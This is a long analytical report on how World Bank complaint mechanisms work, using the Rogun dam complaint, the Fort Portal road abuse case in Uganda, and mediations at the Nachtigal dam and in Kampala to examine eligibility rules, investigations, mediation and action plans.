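Two people signed the Rogun complaint, and four organisations in three countries helped them. Rivers without Boundaries, based in Kazakhstan, represented them and submitted the complaint. The Bank Information Center was to receive information on their behalf, and groups in San Francisco and Prague advised them. Few villagers could assemble such a team themselves, and getting one may depend on whether a campaigner has heard of their project.

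Such support appears to improve a complaint's outcome as well as help people file it. *Accountability in action or inaction?* concludes that help from civil society groups significantly raises the chances that a bank or its client will promise to act and that it will keep the promise. This is plausible because an experienced group knows which rules to cite and can keep asking about a promise after the mechanism is no longer involved. However, groups with few staff have to choose whom to help, and they may choose complaints that already look strong. The finding is therefore better evidence that supported complaints do well than that support would make a weak one succeed. Accountability Counsel, which published the study, also provides this kind of support.

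The Panel's rule on foreign representatives is hardest on people in countries where local groups can't work freely. They most need a foreign group, but must ask the Board for permission to be represented by one. Complainants elsewhere can usually find help at home, so the rule affects them little. The Rogun complainants told the Panel that organisations in Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan were afraid to represent them. The Panel avoided the problem by deciding that they did not need international representation for this complaint and offering to treat the foreign group as an adviser. The countries they lived in were a bigger obstacle to their complaint.

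### Downstream of Rogun

The Task Force reports that management challenged the Panel's decision to admit a recent complaint about cross-border harm, and that the matter went to the Board. It does not name the project, but the Panel's documents point clearly to Rogun.

Rogun is a hydropower dam in Tajikistan on the Vakhsh River, which feeds the Amu Darya. The Amu Darya flows on through Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan towards what remains of the Aral Sea. In December 2024 the Bank approved a $350 million grant towards the dam's total cost of about $6.29 billion. Two months later the Panel received a complaint from two people, one in Turkmenistan and one in Uzbekistan, who said they represented their communities and asked it to keep their names secret.

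They alleged that filling the reservoir would cut the flow into the river's delta by at least 25 per cent, in a region already short of water. Management answered that filling would reduce the water available in the upper basin by only 2.2 per cent and cause "no appreciable harm" downstream. These figures cover different stretches of the river, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. The Panel thought a link between the dam and the alleged harm was plausible, noted that several studies were unfinished, and recommended an investigation on 26 June 2025.

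The Inspection Panel had to explain how people in Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan could be "in the borrower's territory" when the borrower was Tajikistan. It relied on precedents that included complaints about the Yacyretá dam in Argentina, the West African Gas Pipeline and mining infrastructure in Mongolia. In its view, these had established that what matters is where a project causes damage, and the Board had accepted this reading before.

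One of the precedents concerned Rogun itself. In 2010 two people in Uzbekistan complained to the Panel about the dam. The Panel found them eligible but recommended no investigation, partly because the Bank was paying only for studies. It added that people could file again if the Bank paid for construction.

The Inspection Panel's *Sustainable Financing for Rogun Hydropower Project* reports that on 11 November 2025 the Board concluded that a complaint about the Rogun project did not meet the rules on who may file, without judging its merits, and that the Panel closed the case. Evgeny Simonov of Rivers without Boundaries called the decision a refusal based on "legal technicalities" in *"Rivers without Boundaries" criticizes World Bank over dismissal of Rogun concerns* (2025), an article on the Uzbek news site Kun.uz.

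The plain wording of the resolution supports the Board, which has the authority to tell the Panel how to interpret it, but the history of that wording favours the Panel. Directors included the territory requirement in the 1993 text to keep out foreign organisations that had no local complainants, which is a poor reason to reject people who expect to lose their own water. The Bank also accepts that it has responsibilities downstream. Management held consultations in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan about the dam, and the financing agreement requires Tajikistan to avoid appreciable harm to its neighbours. Under the Board's reading, the people protected by that requirement could not complain to the Panel if staff failed to enforce it.

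The Task Force concluded from the disagreement that the resolution needed to be clearer. The Panel's new procedures, dated nine days after the Board's decision, describe eligible complainants as people "in the country where the Bank-financed project is located". Unless the merged office gets a different rule, people in a neighboring country will have to persuade a director, or the whole Board, to request an investigation.

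## How an investigation works

After a complaint passes the Panel's entry tests, management, the Panel and the Board all help decide whether to investigate it. The current steps and time limits come from the 2025 resolution and procedures the Panel issued later that year. Villagers in western Uganda went through an earlier version of these steps in 2015 and 2016, after workers on a Bank-financed road sexually abused girls. The Bank published unusually frank documents about that case, so readers can follow it almost from start to finish.

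### From complaint to authorisation

The Panel has 15 business days to decide whether to register a complaint. Under its procedures, the Panel checks that the complaint is not frivolous, absurd or anonymous, and that at least one part of the project could plausibly have caused the harm. It can ask the complainants for anything that is missing.

Management then has 21 business days to respond. The World Bank resolution gives it four possible positions. It can argue that it followed the rules, or it can admit serious failures and attribute them to itself, to the borrower and other outside factors, or to both. Management has an incentive to blame the borrower alone because the Panel cannot take a case in which the Bank played no part, but the Panel can disagree with management's response.

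The Panel has another 21 business days to write an eligibility report. During this time a team normally visits the area and meets the complainants, local officials and Bank staff. Even if the complaint is eligible, the Panel can decide against recommending an investigation. It considers how serious the alleged harm is, whether the project plausibly caused it, and whether management has admitted its mistakes and offered a good enough solution. In a few cases the Panel has put off its recommendation to give management and the complainants time to settle the matter. Management therefore has a reason to offer a solution early. At this stage the Panel is not allowed to say whether the Bank broke its rules.

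The report goes to the Board on an "absence of objection" basis, which means the recommendation takes effect unless a director asks for a discussion within ten business days. A single request forces a meeting, but if the recommendation is to investigate, the meeting can cover only the eligibility tests.

Once the Board has authorised an investigation, the complainants and the borrower have 30 business days to decide whether to try mediation. If they do, the Panel waits for the outcome, which can take up to 18 months.

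### Fact-finding and the report

The Panel's chair puts one of the three members in charge of the investigation. Within six weeks the Panel publishes a plan listing the questions it will try to answer, and aims to finish within six months after that. Investigators read the project files, interview current and former staff, hire specialists and, if the government consents, visit the area. They may examine only the issues that the Panel recommended for investigation.

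Construction continues during an investigation because the Panel cannot delay a project. If investigators find a danger of imminent or irreversible harm, the Panel can alert the Board and senior management immediately. Both the Panel and management are supposed to decline media requests while the case is open.

The Panel consults management and the complainants during the investigation to check its facts, but its procedures do not provide for either side to comment on a draft report. If the three members cannot agree on the findings, the report gives the majority and minority views.

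The Panel sends its final report to the Board and the president. Complainants receive a table of the findings and can read the full report at the Bank's nearest country office on two consecutive working days. They must first sign a confidentiality agreement, and they cannot copy or photograph anything. This early access is meant to prepare them for talks with management about its action plan. Two days is little time to read a technical report, especially for people who do not read English, the Panel's working language. The report becomes public up to two weeks after the Board considers it.

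The table compares the current limits with the dates of the Ugandan case. Most of the dates come from the Inspection Panel's *Transport Sector Development Project*.

| Stage | Who acts | Current limit | Date completed in the Ugandan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Panel | 15 business days | 28 September 2015, after receipt on 11 September |
| Response to the complaint | Management | 21 business days | 17 December 2015 |
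| Eligibility report | Panel | 21 business days | 8 January 2016 |
| Authorisation | Board | 10 business days, unless a director asks for a discussion | 29 January 2016 |
| Decision on mediation | Complainants and borrower | 30 business days | Not available at the time |
| Investigation | Panel | 6 weeks for the plan, then about 6 months | 4 August 2016 |
| Response to the findings | Management | 6 weeks | 13 October 2016 |
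| Decision on the action plan | Board | None | 22 November 2016 |

If everyone uses all the time allowed and there is no mediation, the Board receives the findings and management's reply about 13 months after the complaint. A failed mediation can add a year and a half. The six months for the investigation is only a target. In a case about a Ugandan road project, the Board authorised an investigation on 12 March 2021 and the Inspection Panel submitted its report on 3 May 2022, almost 14 months later. The current schedule would allow about nine months.

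In the earlier Ugandan case, the Panel finished its own work roughly on time, but management took 80 days to respond to the complaint and ten weeks to respond to the findings.

### The road to Fort Portal

In June 2011 the Board approved a $75 million IDA credit for Uganda, mainly to upgrade the 66-kilometre road from Kamwenge to Fort Portal. The credit added to a $190 million transport project already under way. The Uganda National Roads Authority hired China Railways Seventh Group to do the work, which began in August 2013 and brought about 400 workers into a poor rural area.

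Bank staff had prepared this addition in a hurry. According to the World Bank's *Lessons Learned and Agenda for Action* (2016), based on an internal review, IDA had set aside $70 million that staff had to use within the fiscal year. The preparation budget was $50,000. The road was first proposed for the highest category of environmental and social risk, but staff later put it in a lower one, and the records contain no explanation. The lower category meant less money for supervision and less scrutiny inside the Bank. Wapenhans had described much the same pressure to lend in 1992.

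The contractor was supposed to produce a detailed plan for managing risks at the site. Bank staff asked for it three times from June 2014 but did not receive it until July 2015, almost two years after construction started. Meanwhile, their inspections found unsafe quarries and people who had not received compensation for their land. Pressure from the Bank halted earthworks and quarrying twice in 2014. That November, staff raised the project's social rating from "highly unsatisfactory" to "moderately unsatisfactory". The internal review judged the higher rating premature.

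On 17 December 2014, a letter from people in Bigodi, a town on the road, reached the Bank's office in Kampala. It alleged sexual misconduct and child abuse by road workers. Staff opened it, realised it was for the Panel and sent it on. They also shared it with the government and the roads authority, exposing the complainants to possible retaliation. The Bank then warned the government against reprisals and set up a hotline. It says nobody reported any reprisals.

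The Panel did not register the letter, because management had not known about the abuse and the Panel had to give it a chance to deal with the abuse first. Management sent two fact-finding missions in January and February 2015, made up largely of people already supervising the project. The missions could not confirm the abuse. Staff also hesitated to work with Joy for Children Uganda, a local charity, because it was lobbying the Bank over its safeguards. When they finally visited the villages with the charity in May, the joint team confirmed two cases of child sexual abuse.

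In late August another Bank mission reported that workers' behaviour had improved and that nobody had filed a new misconduct complaint since May. But villagers had already written to the Panel again, in a letter dated 21 August, four days before the mission began (*Request for an Inspection*, 2015). They wrote that they had taken their concerns to the relevant authorities without substantial progress, and 58 people enclosed handwritten notes about how the project had harmed them. The Panel received the letter on 11 September.

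The Bank suspended payments on 22 October. In the World Bank's *Management Response to Request for Inspection Panel Review* (2015), dated 17 December, management admitted that it had broken some of its own rules and supervised the project too weakly. It had found credible evidence of at least three cases of sexual misconduct with minors, one of which led to a pregnancy. It also reported several deaths connected with the works, including a child who drowned in an excavation pit. Management announced that it would cancel the project, and on 22 December the Bank cancelled the funding it had not yet paid out.

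The cancellation came just after the Panel's team had finished its eligibility visit, so accounts that credit the investigation have the order wrong. In a statement published by the World Bank (2016), Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, called cancelling before the Panel had finished a "highly unusual step". The complaint clearly helped bring about the cancellation, but the Accountability Research Center (2018) also points to pressure from international media coverage and from the campaign by local, national and international groups.

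The Panel recommended an investigation even though management had already admitted a good deal. Management's own review of what went wrong with the project relied on files and about 30 interviews with people inside the Bank. The reviewers did not speak to villagers or the Ugandan government, whereas the Panel's investigators met both. According to a World Bank press release (2016), the Panel confirmed the complainants' claims and found many breaches. Supervision visits had not solved problems effectively, and management had been slow to respond to the first letter.

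### Linking the breach to the harm

An investigator has to establish which rule applied, what Bank staff did, and whether their conduct fell short of the rule. The investigator must then decide whether the complainants suffered harm and whether the breach contributed to it. A complete case requires a breach, harm, and a link between them.

The rules in the Ugandan case covered risk assessment and supervision of the work. The borrower prepares the assessment, but Bank staff have to review and approve it. For this road project, staff approved an assessment that warned of workers' camps becoming "hotspots for prostitution or illicit sexual relationships" but offered only vague measures to prevent it. They then let construction begin without the contractor's detailed plan.

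Bank documents differ on what was wrong with the assessment. In its response to the complaint, management wrote that the assessment had clearly identified the risk but proposed measures that were too weak. The internal review concluded a year later that the assessment had also not covered the risk in enough detail. The Bank fell short on either account, but an investigator has to settle such points because a staff member who overlooked a risk made a different mistake from one who knew about it and did too little.

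The Panel measures harm against what would have happened without the project. This comparison is easy to make for girls abused by road workers, but harder for a rise in teenage pregnancies or school dropouts, because early pregnancy and sexual abuse of minors were already common in Uganda.

To establish that the breach contributed to the harm, the investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same contractor had built the same road and Bank staff had followed the rules. This is the hardest part of the reasoning because nobody can observe what would have happened. Staff failures are often omissions, such as not asking for a document or not stopping a payment, and the effect of correcting an omission depends on how the government and the contractor would have responded.

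The evidence from Uganda is mixed, but some of it suggests a link between the Bank's failures and the harm. Someone had written down the risk before work began, staff failed to insist on proper precautions, and the harm that followed was of the kind predicted. Pressure from the Bank had also worked to some extent in 2014. After the second stoppage, the contractor replaced its project manager and the roads authority did better on resettlement. Similar pressure over workers' conduct might have protected some of the girls.

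However, the contractor might well have ignored a better plan too. The roads authority had partly lifted the first stoppage in August 2014, before the contractor met the conditions. In October 2015 the authority formally ordered the contractor to correct 36 breaches of contract. By the deadline, the contractor had corrected one and part of another.

The resolution requires only that the harm "totally or partially" resulted from a serious failure by the Bank, so the Panel did not have to show that any particular girl would have been safe if staff had done their jobs. Gonzalo Castro de la Mata, the Panel's chairman, said the harm had "resulted from management's failures to implement its own policies". The Bank's internal review used the weaker word "contributed", which seems more accurate, because the workers committed the abuse and the contractor and the roads authority had more direct control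 over them than the Bank did.

### Judging only the Bank

Kim blamed the Bank, the Ugandan government and the contractor for what happened, but the Panel could make findings only about the Bank. Under the resolution, its methods should not even "create the impression" that it is investigating the borrower's performance. If no failure by the Bank contributed to the harm, the Panel must say so in its report without analysing the harm or its causes. An investigation can therefore leave people with a serious and genuine grievance without an account of who was responsible.

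The borrower's conduct still matters indirectly in an investigation, because the Bank commits a breach if it fails to hold a borrower to its promises. On the Fort Portal road, for example, the government and the roads authority handled compensation for land poorly, which was a primary cause of people's lasting grievances, according to the internal review. The Panel could not rule on how the government handled the payments, but it could examine whether Bank staff should have accepted a resettlement plan based on outdated information, which put the number of affected people about 600 too low, and whether they should have let construction start before everyone had been paid.

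This approach works best when staff knew about a problem and did little, and less well when a borrower hides one. The roads authority did not tell the Bank about the drowned child or about a fatal shooting, allegedly by one of the contractor's guards, and Bank staff learned of them only in October 2015. If the Bank's supervision had otherwise been good, the Panel might have found little to criticise, even though the deaths would have been just as serious.

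Limiting investigations to the Bank's own conduct has advantages. Governments would be less likely to let investigators in if they expected to be judged themselves, and the Panel has no authority over national police or courts. But the limit means that even a successful complaint covers only part of what happened. In Uganda, the Bank had to urge the government to have the police investigate the workers.

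### What the Bank did and changed

The Board approved management's action plan on 22 November 2016. By then the Bank was paying the charity BRAC to run clubs that supported girls in the area. The clubs had reached 1,061 girls by July 2017, according to the World Bank's *Second Progress Report on the Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (2018). They were also open to girls whose experience of violence had nothing to do with the road, so this number is not a count of the workers' victims. In June 2017 the Board also approved a $40 million project against gender-based violence in Uganda, but the country's cabinet and parliament had still not approved it ten months later.

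By February 2018, 98 per cent of claimants along the Fort Portal road had been paid in full. On another road in the same transport project, Vurra to Oraba, 1,020 of 3,935 claimants were still unpaid. The Bigodi complaint did not concern that road, but this may not be the reason for the difference. Engineers had changed the design of the Vurra road, and officials were still checking whether everyone on the old list had lost land.

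The Bank also made changes beyond Uganda. It wrote staff guidance on the risks of bringing large numbers of workers into a community, strengthened the environmental and social terms in construction contracts, and set up a task force on gender-based violence. Campaigners disagreed about the response. The Bank Information Center's *Children's rights at the World Bank* calls the Bank's approach transparent, while the Bretton Woods Project's *How will the World Bank reform after its disastrous Uganda transport project?* (2017) reports concerns that the Bank would not learn its lesson.

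The *Transport Sector Development Project* entry in Accountability Console, a complaints database run outside the Bank, marks 26 of the Bank's 27 commitments as accomplished and cash compensation as incomplete. The case closed in June 2020. Such a list can confirm that the guidance was written and the counselling provided, but not how much the counselling helped the girls or whether the guidance has prevented abuse on other roads.

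The road went ahead after the Bank cancelled its loan and was substantially complete by July 2017, apparently still under the contractor that the Bank had called unfit. The Bank kept some influence because it had suspended construction on other Ugandan road projects. It agreed to lift that suspension in February 2017, according to the Ugandan newspaper The Observer. Without other loans to hold back, the Bank might have had much less say over compensation and support for the girls.

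### Starting without a complaint

The Panel learned of the alleged abuse in December 2014 but did not begin investigating until early 2016. It cannot open a case on its own initiative, but the Board can order an investigation and a single director can request one. A director can make a request only if management has already had a chance to deal with the matter and the deadline has not passed.

CAO and the African Development Bank's office can open cases without a complaint. Six of the eight compliance cases CAO has opened this way became investigations. According to the World Bank Group Task Force, CAO opened the Kenyan schools case in September 2020 but did not find related complaints eligible until October 2023. Waiting for an eligible complaint could have delayed the case by three years.

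CAO has opened only eight cases on its own initiative in about 18 years, too few to suggest that it searches for problems unnecessarily or neglects people who have complained. The power to choose its own cases may be useful only occasionally, because an office in Washington is unlikely to hear about abuse in a distant village unless someone there reports it.

In Uganda, someone had reported the alleged abuse. If the Panel had had CAO's power, the severity of the alleged harm would have allowed it to open a case in December 2014, about nine months before it registered the second complaint. Management would have lost its chance to solve the problem first, but it took almost half a year to establish that the project was connected to the abuse. An earlier investigation might have led the Bank to suspend payments sooner, as it did within a month of registration in 2015, although the investigation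 itself could not have stopped the work or removed the men responsible.

### Whether the Board should have to agree

The Panel also needs the Board's permission to investigate, while CAO decides for itself. One argument for requiring permission is that the resolution describes the Panel as a fact-finding body acting on behalf of the directors. The directors will have to act on its findings, and may take them more seriously if they authorised the investigation. Their approval also makes it harder for staff to withhold cooperation or for a government to refuse a visit. Governments are members of the Bank as well as its borrowers, and some directors may want a check on an office that can send investigators to their countries.

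The main objection is that directors are not neutral, because they approved the loan and one of them represents the borrowing government. The limits on what they may discuss are supposed to deal with this. But within those limits, if the directors simply confirm that a complaint meets tests the Panel has already applied, their approval adds little except delay. If they interpret the tests differently, as they did over Rogun, they can stop an investigation without considering whether the people who complained are right.

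Waiting for Board approval usually causes only a short delay. The Board took three weeks to authorise the Ugandan investigation, far less time than management took to answer the complaint. The Board's power to refuse an investigation is the more serious concern. CAO's investigations show that a mechanism can work without Board permission, though they mostly concern companies, which no director represents on the Board. Giving the Panel the same freedom would be a bigger concession for borrowing governments, but it would also remove an opportunity for them to protect themselves. The directors would no longer decide whether the Panel investigates a complaint, but they would still receive its report and decide how the Bank responds.

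## Mediation between communities and project developers

Panel reports are about the Bank, but the people who complain often want something from the government or company building the project, such as a better price for their land or a footbridge over a new canal. The Panel cannot make either provide it. One person who had been through a Panel investigation told the World Bank Group Task Force that the resulting action plan had not solved the problems that mattered most to the communities. Campaign groups often say the same.

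Mediation lets complainants negotiate directly with the developer, with help from a neutral mediator who cannot impose a result. Nobody rules on whether Bank staff broke a policy. This probably makes borrowers more willing to take part, but a complaint can then end without anyone establishing what the Bank did wrong.

### How a mediation proceeds

Mediation begins with an assessment, in which staff from the complaints office meet each side and explain the options. CAO's assessment for the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon took almost six months. Both sides must then agree to take part. If the developer refuses, complainants can still seek an investigation.

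The office proposes mediators, whom either side can reject, and each side chooses its negotiators. Communities usually need a committee because hundreds of people cannot negotiate at once. At Nachtigal, they chose ten representatives and five alternates, both men and women, to reflect the different villages, occupations and age groups.

Next, the parties write ground rules on which issues they will discuss, who may advise or observe, and what they must keep confidential. Mediators also train the participants, for example to explain the need behind a demand instead of just repeating it. They meet each side separately before and between the joint sessions.

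The parties often sign interim agreements on easier issues first, which lets each side see whether the other keeps its word. The mechanisms' rules require a final agreement to be consistent with national law and the institution's environmental and social standards. CAO then monitors whether the parties carry it out. The World Bank's Dispute Resolution Service, created in the 2020 reforms, monitors an agreement only if both sides want it to.

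### When complainants get to choose

At CAO and the four other banks in the Task Force's comparison, people can choose between mediation and investigation once the office has accepted their complaint, before anyone has looked for a breach. At the African bank, they can pursue both at once, according to the Accountability Toolkit's *African Development Bank Complaint Pathfinder*. At the World Bank, they can choose mediation only after the Panel has recommended an investigation and the Board has approved it.

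| Mechanism | When mediation becomes available | Route from mediation to investigation | Time limit for mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | After the Board approves an investigation | Automatic if the parties reach no agreement in time | 12 months, extendable to 18 |
| CAO | Once the complaint is eligible | Complainants can choose it if the other side does not carry out an agreement | None, but a review every six months |
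| Asian Development Bank | Once the complaint is eligible | Complainants can choose it if they are dissatisfied | None |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Once the complaint is eligible | Complainants can choose it if they are dissatisfied | 12 months, extendable if there is progress |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | Once the complaint is eligible | Complainants can choose it if they are dissatisfied | None, but the bank expects about a year |
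| African Development Bank | Once the complaint is eligible | Complainants can request it, and the office decides | 1 year, extendable if there is progress |

The World Bank approves an investigation before mediation begins, which gives complainants some security. If the talks fail, they have lost time but can still pursue their case. But a family that only wants compensation must first meet criteria designed for an investigation of the Bank. When the Board rejected the Rogun complaint, the people downstream also lost access to mediation.

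The Task Force also thought that offering mediation only after the Panel has reported signs of a serious breach might steer people away from it, because they may then expect more from an investigation. The Task Force recommended that the World Bank Group let people choose between the two as soon as their complaint is eligible. The policy for the merged office will have to settle when people can make that choice.

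Under the rules that applied at Nachtigal and in Kampala, the Panel had to close a case once the parties signed a mediation agreement. In 2022 dozens of campaign groups asked the Bank to state explicitly that the Panel could investigate any issues the agreement left unresolved, according to Accountability Counsel (2022).

### The Nachtigal dam

Nachtigal is a 420-megawatt hydropower project on Cameroon's Sanaga River, costing about €1.1 billion. Villagers said it had reduced the incomes of fishermen, fish traders and people who dug sand from the river by hand. They also complained that compensation was late and that sacred sites had been destroyed. According to Both ENDS's *Complaint to development banks about the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon*, the project had brought in workers from elsewhere instead of providing the promised local jobs, and villagers reported more malaria and river blindness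 since the forest was cut down.

A network of Cameroonian groups took the complaint to CAO in April 2022. Complaints to the World Bank and the African Development Bank followed. The three offices agreed to run one mediation so the villagers would not have to negotiate with the same company three times.

Almost five months of the World Bank's 12-month limit passed before everyone agreed how the talks would work. The limit began to run on 1 December 2022, and joint sessions started in February 2023. The offices did not sign their own cooperation agreement until 13 April, and the parties settled the ground rules two weeks later.

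In September 2023 the villagers and the dam company signed an interim agreement on the census of affected people, sacred sites, local suppliers, and training and jobs. They set up a joint committee to monitor it, and in May 2024 both sides confirmed that they had carried it out. On 30 May they signed a final agreement. It includes support for fishermen, fish traders and sand workers, benefits for whole communities, and health and environmental projects, according to the *Notice of Dispute Resolution Agreement* (2024) from the World Bank Accountability Mechanism, which then oversaw the Bank's mediation service.

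The complainants told the mediators that the agreement satisfactorily addressed their concerns. Their supporters were also pleased. The Coalition for Human Rights in Development's *Green Development Advocates* describes bringing three mechanisms into one process as a clear success for communities.

It is harder to tell how much the villagers have received. The parties kept the agreement confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the promised support with the income fishermen lost. CAO's public record of the case, *Cameroon*, reports that by March 2026, almost two years after the signing, the parties were still meeting regularly and had made progress, but it gives no figures for people paid or jobs provided.

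### The Kampala drainage channel

The dispute in Kampala began on 3 December 2020, when officials from the city authority arrived in the Kawaala neighbourhood with armed guards and gave residents 28 days to leave, according to Accountability Counsel's *Uganda*. Over the next two days they destroyed some homes with excavators. The city was clearing land to widen the Lubigi drainage channel with World Bank money.

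Residents complained to the Panel in June 2021, and their complaint became the Dispute Resolution Service's first case. At first they did not want to be in the same room as city officials. The mediators held online meetings that concealed the residents' identities, and moved to face-to-face talks once the two sides trusted each other more. The mediators worked in English and Luganda, and had to make sure that everyone understood the metric measurements used in the land surveys.

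Some of the most useful work took place outside meetings. In April 2022 surveyors marked the edges of the channel while residents watched, and the city clarified that it needed a strip 80 metres wide. The following month they measured how much of each plot the channel would take. The parties also hired an independent expert on land values and confined construction to a 600-metre stretch while they negotiated.

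On 31 May 2023 they signed a final agreement. The city promised higher rates for land, to reflect the time since its 2017 valuation, and applied them even to people it had already paid. It was supposed to pay everyone with the right documents by 30 June, but it asked for an extension to August and then another to October. In March 2025 it reported that it had processed every payment but one.

In all, 143 people received money, according to the World Bank Dispute Resolution Service's *Follow-up Report* (2025). The remaining payment concerned a plot whose ownership was disputed. The claimants reached a settlement in 2025, but the city had not paid them when the Service finished its report that October.

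Staff turnover at the city authority and poor records caused much of the delay. The community had negotiated as a group, but more than 140 claims then needed separate follow-up, which the mediators continued for 23 months. Without them, some residents would probably have waited longer.

### What the Kampala complainants objected to

Accountability Counsel and the Ugandan group Witness Radio had advised the residents. Accountability Counsel's *One Year Later, Justice is Delayed* (2024) reported that some people were still unpaid a year after the signing. Sewage was seeping into farms, and the unfinished channel still flooded when it rained, washing away and contaminating crops. Children still had no safe bridge across the channel on their way to school.

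They also objected to how the talks ended. In Accountability Counsel's *Response by Advisers of Project Affected Peoples to the DRS Follow-Up Report* (2025), the two groups write that nobody had told the residents' representatives beforehand that the signing would be that day. Government security officials were present. The groups also write that the Service announced on the spot that elected representatives could no longer decide for everyone, and that each resident had to sign personally to benefit.

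The list of signatories is consistent with the last point. According to the World Bank Accountability Mechanism's *Notice of Dispute Resolution Agreement* (2023), 15 elected representatives and more than 100 other residents signed, whereas at Nachtigal the ten representatives signed for the communities. Arguably, people should be asked to consent individually to the price of their own land. But if the advisers are right about the timing, residents had little chance to consult anyone, and those who wanted to hold out for other improvements risked losing their own compensation.

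The two sides disagree about what the agreement contains. The Service reports that the final agreement incorporated a record of the interim agreements, which had covered livelihoods. The advisers reply that it omitted the livelihood commitments and that no programme followed. The Service itself describes only three awareness sessions in 2022, with visits to demonstration farms and talks about loans, which is far less than most people would call restoring a livelihood. Several residents also told the Service that it could have done more about livelihoods, bridges and relocation.

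The Service's report says that the mediators dealt with threats and reprisals several times, so the advisers overstate when they write that it fails to acknowledge threats against residents. The report gives no details, however. Outsiders cannot check most of the other disputed points because the agreement is confidential, and the advisers say the Service refused to show it even to them.

### Should there be a deadline?

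Both mediations used almost all of the 18 months allowed. In Kampala the parties signed on the final day, and at Nachtigal they signed with one day left. This fits the Dispute Resolution Service's view that firm deadlines push people to settle. A deadline can also protect complainants, because a family without an income usually suffers more from delay than a developer that can keep building. Some participants in CAO's mediations, which have no fixed time limit, have complained about how long the process takes.

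CAO has long argued that complex disputes may need several years and that flexibility is essential. The two World Bank cases give this argument some support. The Task Force examined both and found that the deadline had helped produce an agreement but had left issues that the parties had to negotiate over the following months. By then the Panel had closed the case, so the complainants could no longer fall back on an investigation if those talks went badly.

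The Task Force proposed that the parties agree on a timetable and that the head of the office review progress every six months, and more closely after two years. This seems better than a fixed limit, particularly when several institutions need months to organise a joint process. But the head would have to be willing to end talks that a developer was using only to gain time.

### What the satisfaction surveys can tell

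CAO surveyed participants in 23 mediations between 2017 and 2024 and gave the results to the Task Force. On a ten-point scale, community complainants and companies rated both the process and the outcome roughly 7 to 8. Complainants from campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations rated them roughly 5 to 7.

Communities and companies gave similar scores, which is good evidence against the idea that mediation generally pleases developers at villagers' expense. Campaign groups may have given lower scores because they compare an agreement with what the institution's rules require or with what other communities have won, while villagers compare it with having nothing. They may also speak more freely because they do not live next to the project.

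However, the Task Force published only these ranges, without the number of respondents or the response rate. People who left the talks early or distrusted CAO may have been less likely to reply. Scores also depend on timing, since a Kampala resident might have given a high score just after receiving compensation and a much lower one after the next flood. The figures also exclude the World Bank's public-sector cases, where the other party is a government with its own police.

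### Giving up a public finding

Critics object that poor people in mediation bargain with a powerful developer and give up a public finding in return. *Accountability in action or inaction?* found that many communities faced unequal processes and exclusion from decision-making. The Kampala residents were negotiating with the authority that had tried to evict them. Five days after they signed an agreement, the Panel closed the case (Inspection Panel, 2023). It therefore never ruled on whether Bank staff had allowed the city to break the resettlement rules, and other communities have no finding from this case to cite.

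Defenders of mediation can reply that people choose it because it offers what an investigation cannot. The Panel could not have ordered Kampala to raise its land prices. An investigation can still lead to compensation indirectly, as it did on the Fort Portal road, but complainants do not take part when management negotiates its action plan with the government. Some Kampala residents also told the Dispute Resolution Service that its training and mediators had helped them deal with officials on more equal terms. Even their advisers, despite their criticism, say they believe mediation can provide a meaningful remedy.

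Complainants who try mediation need not give up an investigation. Most of the other banks let them request one if they are dissatisfied with mediation, and the World Bank could do the same. It could also publish the general terms of each agreement while keeping individual payments private. The parties in Kampala eventually agreed to disclose the broad terms of theirs.

Such a change might make some settlements harder to reach. The Panel investigates the Bank, so the prospect of avoiding an investigation matters most to Bank management. Managers attend mediations only as observers, but Kampala's city authority told the Service that management's role in financing and supervising projects can strongly affect the result. If an investigation could still follow a settlement, managers might have less reason to press a government for a generous offer.

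## What follows a finding: action plans, compensation and lawsuits

When the Panel or CAO finds that staff broke the rules and that this contributed to harm, management has to propose an action plan. Complainants depend on that plan because neither office can order a payment or a repair. The people who write it work for the institution whose failures they are supposed to correct, and they usually need the cooperation of a government or company that had a larger part in the damage.

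### From a finding to a plan

After a Panel report, Bank management negotiates with the borrower over anything the borrower would have to do, then sends the action plan to the Board for approval.

IFC and MIGA follow similar steps after a CAO report. According to IFC/MIGA (2025), their managers must consult both the complainants and the client while drafting the action plan, but they can include an action that involves the client only if the client agrees. Complainants have no such veto. Requiring the client's agreement is practical because IFC cannot clean up a company's site without the company, but it also lets a company keep an expensive measure out of the plan by refusing it.

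Some plans are fairly technical. The plan that the IFC and MIGA boards approved in September 2025 for a group of hydropower plants in Georgia covers villages' water supply and wildlife protection (IFC 2025). The directors can also approve a plan while rejecting the finding behind it, as they did in June 2026 for 18 people who had complained about microfinance in Cambodia (IFC 2026).

Once the Board has approved a plan, management carries out its own part, supervises the rest and reports on progress. If nobody else checks, the directors have to rely on management's account of its own work, as they did with the Narmada dam.

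### Who may recommend and who may check

The World Bank Group Task Force compared what six mechanisms can do under their current rules after they find a breach.

| Mechanism | May it recommend remedies? | May it monitor the action plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel (2025) | No | Only if the Board agrees in that case |
| CAO (2021) | Yes, for the project and to prevent future breaches | Yes |
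| Asian Development Bank (2012) | No, but management may consult it | Yes |
| Inter-American Development Bank (2015) | Yes, mainly on systemic problems | Yes |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (2019) | Yes, for the project and the bank's procedures | Yes |
| African Development Bank (2021) | Yes, including financial redress | Yes |

The Panel can find that staff accepted a bad resettlement plan, but it cannot recommend that the families get new land. One argument for this limit is that management knows better what a borrower can deliver and should take full responsibility for the action plan. But management can then address the breach of policy without helping the families, for example by promising new guidance for staff.

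In Bolivia, the Panel traced harm from a road project to management's failure to follow its own policies. People there still report receiving no redress, according to *The World Bank Group has a rare chance*, a 2026 opinion piece from the Bank Information Center. Management was still carrying out its action plan in spring 2026, so some of them may yet receive redress, but the Panel had no power to recommend what that redress should be.

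The Task Force wants the merged office to be able to recommend remedies for both public and private projects, and to comment on draft plans. The World Bank Group's internal auditors had already suggested in 2025 that the Panel should comment on whether a draft is suitable and sufficient. To avoid disputes over detail, the Task Force wants investigators to focus on results. For example, if an environmental assessment overlooked an indigenous group's seasonal migration, investigators should recommend restoring the group's access to the land it uses, and let management decide whether to hire a migration expert.

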